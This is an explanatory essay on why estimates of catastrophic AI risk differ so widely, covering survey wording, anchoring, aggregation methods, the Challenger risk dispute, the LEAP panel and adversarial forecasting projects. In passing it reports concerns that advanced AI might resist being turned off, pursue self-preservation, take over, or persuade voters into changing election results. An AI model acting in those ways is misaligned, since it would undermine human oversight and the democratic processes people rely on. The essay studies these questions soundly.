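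*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that imprecise and contested probabilities, drawn from expert judgment, are common throughout risk management. Governments have to use them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence behind the estimates but recommends that policymakers use other tools for handling uncertainty alongside probabilities.

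The most sympathetic reply from the worried side is *Science and speculation* (Cotra, May 2026), which compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumours about a defendant even though rumours carry some information, because a system that admitted them would do more harm than good. Scientific norms such as peer review and preregistration also exclude informative evidence, but they produce a stock of facts so well supported that people can accept them whatever their priors. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100,000 would bring even the sceptic who started at 1 in 1,000 to 99%. Cotra doubts that loosening these norms would produce careful AI regulation, and thinks vaccine bans are a more likely result.

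Conservative scientific norms can delay agreement on a correct argument. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. His argument was speculative but broadly right, and by Cotra's estimate a scientific consensus took about eighty more years. There may not be that much time with AI, and Cotra thinks the conservative norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed". She cites a randomised trial which found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. When her colleagues tried to test tools from late 2025, the design failed because programmers left the study or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

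Cotra still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support technical standards, since researchers can now test systems that were hypothetical ten years ago. Persuasion is a fairly good candidate for such a consensus, because randomised experiments have already shown that chatbots can change opinions, and this evidence should convince people with very different priors. The effects of that persuasion on a democracy remain speculative in Cotra's sense, so a government that considers only established facts will see a much smaller danger than one that also considers plausible arguments.

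### The chance that the argument is wrong

Sceptics who do have a calculation behind their low estimate face a different problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

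The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model of election influence puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model is seriously flawed, and that the risk is 2% if it is. The case where the model is sound contributes 0.95 × 0.001%, or just under 0.001%, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.05 × 2%, or 0.1%. The total is about 0.1%, roughly 100 times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is flawed.

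In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw in the report is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. Neither assumption is extreme. One statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though mostly from rounding and copying.

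Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the decay of one ingredient, lithium-7, even though they understood the theory. Such mistakes are more likely in longer arguments. A safety argument for a particle collider on Long Island had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of error overall, far more than the risk the argument was meant to rule out. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the argument, though their corrected estimate of the danger was still tiny.

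People can't use the formula to raise a low estimate as far as they like, because a flawed argument for safety is not an argument for danger. The risk given a flaw needs its own justification. If that risk were 0.01% instead of 2%, the total in the election example would be about 1 in 69,000, hardly different from the model's answer. The risk given a flaw is another prior, so worried and sceptical people would still disagree about the 2%.

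The formula also lowers very high estimates. If someone's argument implies a 95% chance of doom, but they think the argument has a 40% chance of being flawed and would estimate 2% without it, they should report about 58%. Estimates in the middle barely move if flaws are rare. The formula applies to the output of a specific argument. A superforecaster's 0.1% may instead be an overall judgment that already allows for error, and applying the formula to it would then count the same doubt twice.

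Anyone can honestly reduce the error term by finding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and that if stable ones were dangerous, they would already have destroyed certain stars that still exist. A sceptic about AI persuasion could likewise combine political campaigns' weak record of persuading people with evidence that courts and later elections can undo the damage.

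### Engineers and managers at NASA

Informed people have disagreed this widely before. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

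They had chosen different comparison classes. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early design errors, Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people. Because the Shuttle did, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

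In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones traces the habit to the moon programme. An early analysis had given less than a 5% chance of success, and NASA's administrator stopped the work because he feared such numbers would harm the agency. When a later study found that the Shuttle's type of booster failed about once in 40 launches, NASA replaced that figure with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

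The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same damage. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal would fail. Managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion showed that nobody understood what was happening.

Interests may also have mattered. Feynman suggested that managers exaggerated to protect their funding, or sincerely believed their figure because they had lost touch with their engineers. Jones also reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan first suspected misconduct but later concluded that managers had followed the rules and had gradually come to regard the damage as normal. The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure,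 while engineers at a NASA centre estimated 1 in 300.

The Shuttle's flight record eventually settled the argument. By 2011 NASA had flown the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The chance of exactly two losses was 24% if the risk per flight was a constant 1 in 100, and below one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is about 260,000, so someone who had been 99.9% sure of the managers' figure, with the engineers' as the only alternative, should have ended up more than 99% sure of the engineers'. The loss of *Challenger* alone, on the 25th flight, should have made that person 44% sure of the engineers' figure.

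Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of a retrospective NASA study that put the risk at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If so, NASA had only a 7% chance of 24 successes in a row. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after the accidents had shown engineers what to fix.

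Everyone in the dispute agreed on what losing a Shuttle meant, and Shuttles flew repeatedly. The true risk was also high enough to show up within a few dozen flights, first as damage and then as a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that AI differs from this case only in degree, because the engineers had no large statistical trials of the Shuttle either. They did have data from 2,900 flights of similar rockets, far more than anyone has for superintelligent AI. Persuasion falls somewhere between the Shuttle and superintelligent AI. Elections recur, and researchers can look for early damage, but people will disagree about whether AI changed a particular result. A 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe per election could easily go unnoticed for decades.

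### Does knowledge cause concern?

If priors and trust in argument come from what people have read, reading more might narrow their disagreements. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the most direct attempt to examine this among AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship where Field did the study.

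Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each respondent then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives. The clusters were not entirely opposed, since at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% agreed) and that people generally overstate those risks (43% agreed).

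Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the overall link between familiarity and concern was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

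Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. An engineer who has never considered why a capable system might resist being turned off could well change their mind after hearing the argument. But people may equally have sought out the research because they were already worried. The familiarity scale may also measure whether respondents know the terms more than whether they understand the ideas, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

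Only the randomly assigned passages could distinguish between these explanations, and they had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that a little knowledge is enough to create concern, because the passages took under five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, got past that stage. Sceptics could also argue that worried people need to read more, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. A better test would follow students who apply for an oversubscribed AI safety course that allots places by lottery, and compare the views of those who got in with those who didn't.

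### Who joins which group

People choose their professions partly because of what they already believe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many researchers enter AI because they think it can change the world, and that anyone who believes AI is that powerful can reasonably fear it too. They describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber in which giving a high probability of doom signals commitment. They add that forecasting attracts many people from effective altruism who already worry about such risks.

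The choice of participants also shaped the 2023 project. Rosenberg and colleagues found the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Because superforecasters have often done well by expecting little to change, they may be poor judges of an extraordinary year.

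Motives can distort judgment on both sides. One commenter on the project said that safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This comparison makes superforecasters look more neutral, but it leaves out people in industry, who can lose a great deal if the public decides that AI is dangerous. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated.

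None of this shows which estimate is right. Most cardiologists probably believed, correctly, that heart disease is dangerous even before they trained. But selection affects how much weight an outsider should give to agreement within a group. Participants on both sides of the 2023 project thought that a future change of mind among their own peers would be one of the most informative things they could learn. That is sensible if the peers investigate for themselves. But if ten researchers have all taken their estimate from the same colleague, an eleventh who defers to them is relying on one person's judgment.

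## How the way of asking changes the number

People can also base their estimates on cues in the question. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When the organisers instead gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

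The first figure is 750,000 times the second, a far bigger difference than the 167-fold gap between the worried and sceptical groups of 2023. The larger gap arose without anyone learning anything new about the danger.

The organisers changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The examples may have worked through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65. A lightning statistic is more informative than the wheel, since people can use it to judge how rare a 1 in 300,000 event is.

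The format could have had a large effect even without the examples. Someone asked for a percentage will probably think of whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. In the "1 in X" format, 5% becomes "1 in 20", which sounds like something that happens all the time, and adding three more zeros to X is easy. An experiment with four groups, using each format with and without the examples, would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples.

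Neither of the public's answers looks like a considered belief. Tournament participants put the risk of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes alone at about 0.004%, which is 600 times the public's lower figure for extinction.

Katja Grace runs the surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she doubts that researchers who say 5% might also mean something far smaller. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that the many researchers who gave 10% or more can hardly all have meant tiny numbers. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. This last argument is the strongest, because people who have thought more have had more chances to compare extinction with other rare events.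 The first depends on people having a number in mind before anyone asks them, and the public survey suggests that many don't.

### Anchors for experts

Earlier estimates can influence experts too. The tournament's background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The median of the AI experts' first private forecasts of extinction by 2100 was 6%. One participant, who gave 22%, suspected that many others had taken the published estimates of 10% as the pessimists' view and had not wanted to look more extreme.

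But superforecasters had the same reading list, and their first median was 0.5%. Perhaps they are better at ignoring anchors, or distrusted estimates that came mostly from people connected with effective altruism. The experts may also have known the published figures for years, in which case the list had little effect on their estimates.

Published estimates now also reach people through chatbots. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models one of AI Impacts' questions. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models probably reflect an average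 of what people have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. People therefore learn very little about the risk from finding that several chatbots give similar estimates.

### Why small probabilities are hard to state

Suppose 100 people all believe that the chance of some disaster is 0.01%, but a survey accepts only whole percentages. If 90 of them enter 0% and ten enter 1%, the average is ten times too high, at 0.1%, and the median is too low, at 0%.

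People also have habitual answers for events they know nothing about. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who write "50%" mean only that they have no idea. For disasters, people may write 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". This would fit a result from AI Impacts, in which researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. Grace reasonably uses this to show that the survey's result was not produced by worried people joining in large numbers. But it also means that half of the people who had barely considered the question gave 5% or more.

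Asking people to choose a range instead of writing a number can also distort the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the question Kauk used but offered ranges as answers. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The ranges may explain only a little of the difference, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, AI had advanced for more than two years, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. But with 20-point ranges, someone whose estimate is 0.1% has to tick the same box as someone whose estimate is 15%, and both count as 10% in the average.

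Practice would help people estimate very small probabilities, but they can't get any. A weather forecaster who says "30%" finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 30% of the time. Someone who makes 1,000 forecasts of 0.1% should expect one of the events to happen. Seeing none happen is only about 2.5 times as likely when the true rate is 1 in 10,000 as when it is 1 in 1,000, so even 1,000 forecasts would barely help distinguish the two rates.

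Scoring rules don't help much either. The Brier score, which forecasting tournaments commonly use, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. The difference is so small that a forecaster can earn an excellent record without learning to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

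### Nearly identical questions

AI Impacts divides its respondents at random among three versions of its question about extinction, so differences between the answers should come from the wording or from chance. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, the results were:

| What probability do you put on... | Median |
|---|---|
| future AI advances leading to human extinction, or to a loss of human power that is just as severe and lasting? | 5% |
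| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome? | 10% |
| future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years? | 5% |

The first two rows can't both be right, because every extinction caused by a failure to control AI is also an extinction caused by AI, so the narrower event can't be more probable. Grace (2022) found the same reversal in the previous edition and called it weird. She attributed it to different people answering the two questions and to the median being close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People round to these figures, so the median can double when a few answers change from 5% to 10%. This may be the whole explanation, though the reversal recurred in 2023 with a much larger sample.

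The other possibility is that naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. Another group gave 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations, although the first question already included that case. Questions about persuasion are very prone to this effect. A question about "deepfakes that swing a close election and let the winner abolish the courts" could easily get a higher answer than one about "AI ending a democracy", though it covers only a small fraction of the ways that could happen.

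The third row is odd too, because a 100-year deadline did not change the median. Researchers may expect any such disaster to happen within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

These differences are small overall. A factor of two doesn't explain much of a gap between 25% and 0.1%, and AI Impacts has a fair case that the median of at least 5% survives changes of wording. Wording affected dates much more. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The corresponding date for when machines could take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

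Larger differences come from asking for something other than a probability. In the same survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. A person can be extremely concerned about a harm that is mild but certain, or terrible but unlikely, so nobody can convert these ratings into probabilities. Nobody can convert views on policy either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

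A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the replies as evidence that researchers mostly aren't concerned about that threat. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already objected that AI Impacts' framing of its question was not neutral. But a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still name misinformation or lost jobs as the biggest worry, because those are nearer and more certain. The open question shows what comes to mind first, while AI Impacts' question gets a number from people who might never have mentioned extinction. Only 4% of those invited answered the London team, compared with 15% for AI Impacts, which makes it somewhat harder to say whom the London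 replies represent.

### Combining the answers

Once the answers are in, somebody has to turn them into one figure, and the choice of average can change the result more than any of the wordings above. The 1,321 researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The difference grows when most of the estimates are small. Suppose nine people put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth says 30%. The table shows three averages, and what happens to them if one person's answer changes:

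| | Nine say 0.1%, one says 30% | The 30% becomes 90% | One of the nine says 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.046% |
| Mean | 3.1% | 9.1% | 3.1% |

To get the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability to odds, multiply the ten figures together, take the tenth root and convert back.

The median is the right choice for describing what a typical member of the group thinks, and joke answers and typing errors barely affect it. Its weakness is that it doesn't reflect how far the dissenter's answer is from the others. If the tenth person has seen secret test results, that information is lost.

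The mean suits a decision-maker who thinks that one of the ten has the right model of the world but can't tell which. For them, there is a 10% chance that the risk is 30% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%, which gives an overall risk of 3.1%. *Probing the Improbable* uses the same arithmetic in its formula for flawed arguments. The calculation depends on the dissenter being as likely to be right as anyone else, and a single crank can multiply the result by 30.

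The geometric mean of odds treats the ten answers as noisy readings of the same quantity, with errors that multiply instead of adding. It also fits well with likelihood ratios, because if all ten people see evidence that multiplies their odds by five, the combined odds are also multiplied by exactly five, which isn't true of the ordinary mean. Ville Satopää and colleagues reported in 2014 that averaging the logarithms of the odds, and then pushing the result away from 50%, beat the ordinary mean and the median on geopolitical questions. Those questions had answers within months, so the result may not carry over to rare disasters. The method is also awkward for AI risk because one answer of 0% makes the combined figure zero, whatever everybody else thinks, and one absurdly small answer can outweigh the dissenter, as the last column shows.

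### Procedures for getting better answers

Researchers have developed several procedures to reduce these problems, and each deals with a different one.

The oldest method is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and MIT used for its ranking of AI risks. Participants answer anonymously over repeated rounds. Anonymity means that junior members needn't defer to famous ones, and the repetition gives a person who misread the question a chance to notice. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one. But people may also move towards the middle just because it is the middle, and if everyone starts from the same anchor, three rounds will make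 them more confident in it.

The IDEA protocol, which the Australian ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues developed, adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each person first researches the question alone, then writes down the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with it tend to set too narrow a range around it. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses them with a facilitator, who draws out different readings of the question and evidence that only some members have. The members don't have to agree, and each makes a second private estimate, which the organiser averages with the others.

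For persuasion, most of the benefit would probably come from the discussion, because participants would quickly discover that one was thinking of fraud and another of coups. In a test on published studies whose replication results were already known, groups using a version of the protocol correctly judged whether a finding would replicate in 84% of cases. However, discussion can't supply evidence that nobody has, and the final average still gives careless and careful members equal weight.

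The mathematician Roger Cooke tackled that last problem by testing the experts. The organiser mixes the real questions with "seed" questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest values, and one above the highest. An expert who finds eight true answers outside the range is badly overconfident. Experts get more weight the better their answers fit this pattern and the narrower their ranges are, and those who fit it too poorly get no weight.

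In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 applications by using some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. In most, the weighted panel did better than one in which everyone counted equally. For AI risk, it is hard to find seed questions that resemble the real one. Skill at guessing next year's chip prices may have little to do with skill at judging the chance of extinction. Persuasion is easier, because an organiser could have experts predict the results of experiments that were finished but not yet published. This would identify people who understand how chatbots affect opinions, but not necessarily those who understand the later effects on a democracy.

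Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, scores people on how well they guess a group's forecasts. It is meant for questions that nobody can settle in time. If two groups are guessing each other's answers and each expects the other to reason carefully towards the truth, each does best by doing the same. In a 2021 paper, Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues reported that, on questions that did get answers, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right.

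One objection is that this method rewards people for guessing the conventional view. Someone with good private reasons to believe the risk is 20% should still predict 3% if that's what the others will say. When everyone has read the same list of 5% estimates, 5% is a sensible guess at everyone else's answer. The tournament partly avoided this problem by collecting participants' own forecasts separately. People who guess others' answers well tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same is true of forecasts for 2100.

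### What the LEAP panel measures

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of the panel whose estimates of catastrophe appeared earlier. The panel was designed to follow the same people over several years. It had 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing.

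For quantities, they gave a range as well as a single figure. For example, the median expert thought that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but also saw a one-in-four chance that the figure would be below 9%. (The experts had seen a baseline of 2% for the current share. A later version of the research behind it put the figure at about 4%, so the panel may have had an anchor that was too low.)

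Ranges like these make it possible to separate the variation that comes from each expert's own uncertainty from the variation that comes from differences between experts. Across all the questions that allowed a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to experts' own uncertainty and 51% to differences between them. If the experts all agreed on a typical range, about half of the variation would remain.

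So when two experts give figures that are far apart, each may find the other's figure perfectly possible. But this result covers quantities such as electricity use and investment. A probability of extinction is a single number with no range attached, and nobody has broken down the disagreement about it in the same way.

Even this careful project misreported one of its questions. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and the paper said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid one. An online commenter noticed that the experts hadn't given that probability. They had estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match. Like reciprocal scoring, this lets the organisers score a forecast by other people's judgments.

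The two numbers can be very different. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" would answer 23%, while thinking it practically impossible that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The commenter compared this to an election, where a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might well have a 90% chance of winning. The blogger titotal raised the point with the Forecasting Research Institute, which rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The data hadn't changed, but the experts had not given a probability of rapid progress, so it was a mistake to quote the original 23% as one.

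### A better question about persuasion

A question that avoided most of these problems might go like this:

> Assume that AI in 2030 matches LEAP's description of rapid progress. What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, AI persuasion changes the winner of a national election in a country of more than 10 million people? "AI persuasion" means using AI systems to talk with voters, or to write messages to them, in order to influence their votes. It changes the winner if at least four of five named election scholars judge in December 2031 that another candidate or party would probably have won had the same people spent the same money on the methods of 2021.

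This wording leaves out fraud and emotional dependence, which need questions of their own. The threshold is a changed winner, because almost any campaign that uses AI could claim some "influence". The comparison with 2021 excludes votes that ordinary advertising would have won anyway. Forecasters would answer a second time assuming slow AI progress, as in many of the Forecasting Research Institute's risk questions. That way, two people who expect different rates of progress don't appear to disagree about persuasion.

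A changed election result isn't in itself a catastrophe, so a follow-up question could be how likely the country is to have stopped holding competitive elections by 2040 if the result is changed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of lasting harm by this route, and comparing two forecasters' answers to each question shows where they disagree.

The question's weak point is that it relies on scholars' judgment. A campaign that nobody detects would not be counted, and reasonable scholars could disagree about what swung a close vote. Strictly speaking, the answer is a forecast of what scholars will conclude, and anyone reporting it should say so, given what happened to LEAP.

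Half of the forecasters, chosen at random, would answer with a percentage, using as many decimal places as they liked, and the other half would complete "1 in X". Nobody would see example probabilities or earlier estimates until they had committed to a first answer. They would then read one another's reasons, discuss them and answer again in private. The organisers would publish every answer along with the median. They would compare the two formats before comparing experts with superforecasters, because a tenfold gap between experts and superforecasters would hardly be worth explaining if the medians for the two formats were a hundredfold apart.

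## What happened when the two sides worked together

Scientists who disagree usually run separate experiments and then criticise each other's. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes an alternative, adversarial collaboration, in which opposing scientists design decisive tests together. They try to agree beforehand on what each result would mean, so that neither side can explain it away later.

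In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez got opposite results when they studied whether people work harder towards goals they helped choose. They designed new experiments together, with a mediator, and traced much of the conflict to the instructions they had given participants. Erez had only told people their assigned goals, while Latham had also given reasons for them. Daniel Kahneman later made this kind of collaboration better known by working with his own critics on subjects such as regret and loss aversion.

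Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Still, it suggests that a successful collaboration produces a test both sides accept and a better idea of when each side is right, but seldom converts anyone to the opposing view.

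### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the participants in its 2023 project to look for cruxes in place of an experiment. Cruxes are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' estimates of the long-term risk.

The institute chose 11 sceptics from its 2022 tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had argued their case well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. All participants argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views.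 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

These were the estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167. Measured in odds, the gap between the groups started at more than eight doublings and shrank by about two-thirds of one.

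Even that small change came in large part from the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had signed the public statement on extinction. Another participant moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

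Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. One who raised the estimate had initially put the risk at one in 100 million. This sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards, so concluded that it must already be too low and multiplied it by ten. This reasoning is sound, since people who expect to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

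Rosenberg and colleagues published their report in March 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. They considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or had different worldviews that went beyond AI.

### Whether they understood each other

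Some readers of the 2022 tournament suspected that its participants had not properly understood the opposing arguments. At the end of the 2023 project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants said sceptics thought that killing everyone is very hard, that extinction would need many things to go wrong, and that the case for expecting it is mostly theoretical. The sceptics gave much the same arguments. The sceptics also correctly reported that the concerned participants thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make developers careless.

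This is decent evidence that the two sides don't simply misunderstand each other, though the researchers judged the match themselves. A stricter test would be to mix each side's summaries of its opponents' arguments with the opponents' own arguments and check whether readers could tell them apart. In one mismatch, sceptics often listed the need for caution about unlikely disasters among the best arguments for concern, but the concerned participants rarely did, because they didn't think disaster was unlikely.

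Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. People can summarise an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing, and eight weeks may be too short to reach that understanding.

### How to measure a crux

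To test the second explanation, that the groups expected different things by 2030, participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. One of the four was about economic growth up to 2070. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers worked out what the probability of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

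They then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a yes to the crux:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms make the measure sensitive to ratios, which Rosenberg and colleagues wanted because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They also compared each question with the best one imaginable, which would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

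In one of the report's two examples, a concerned person starts with an estimate of 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these figures must average the starting 25%. If they averaged 27%, the person would already expect to end up higher and should raise the estimate now, as the sceptic with the tiny estimate did. This crux provides about 5% of the information that a perfect answer would.

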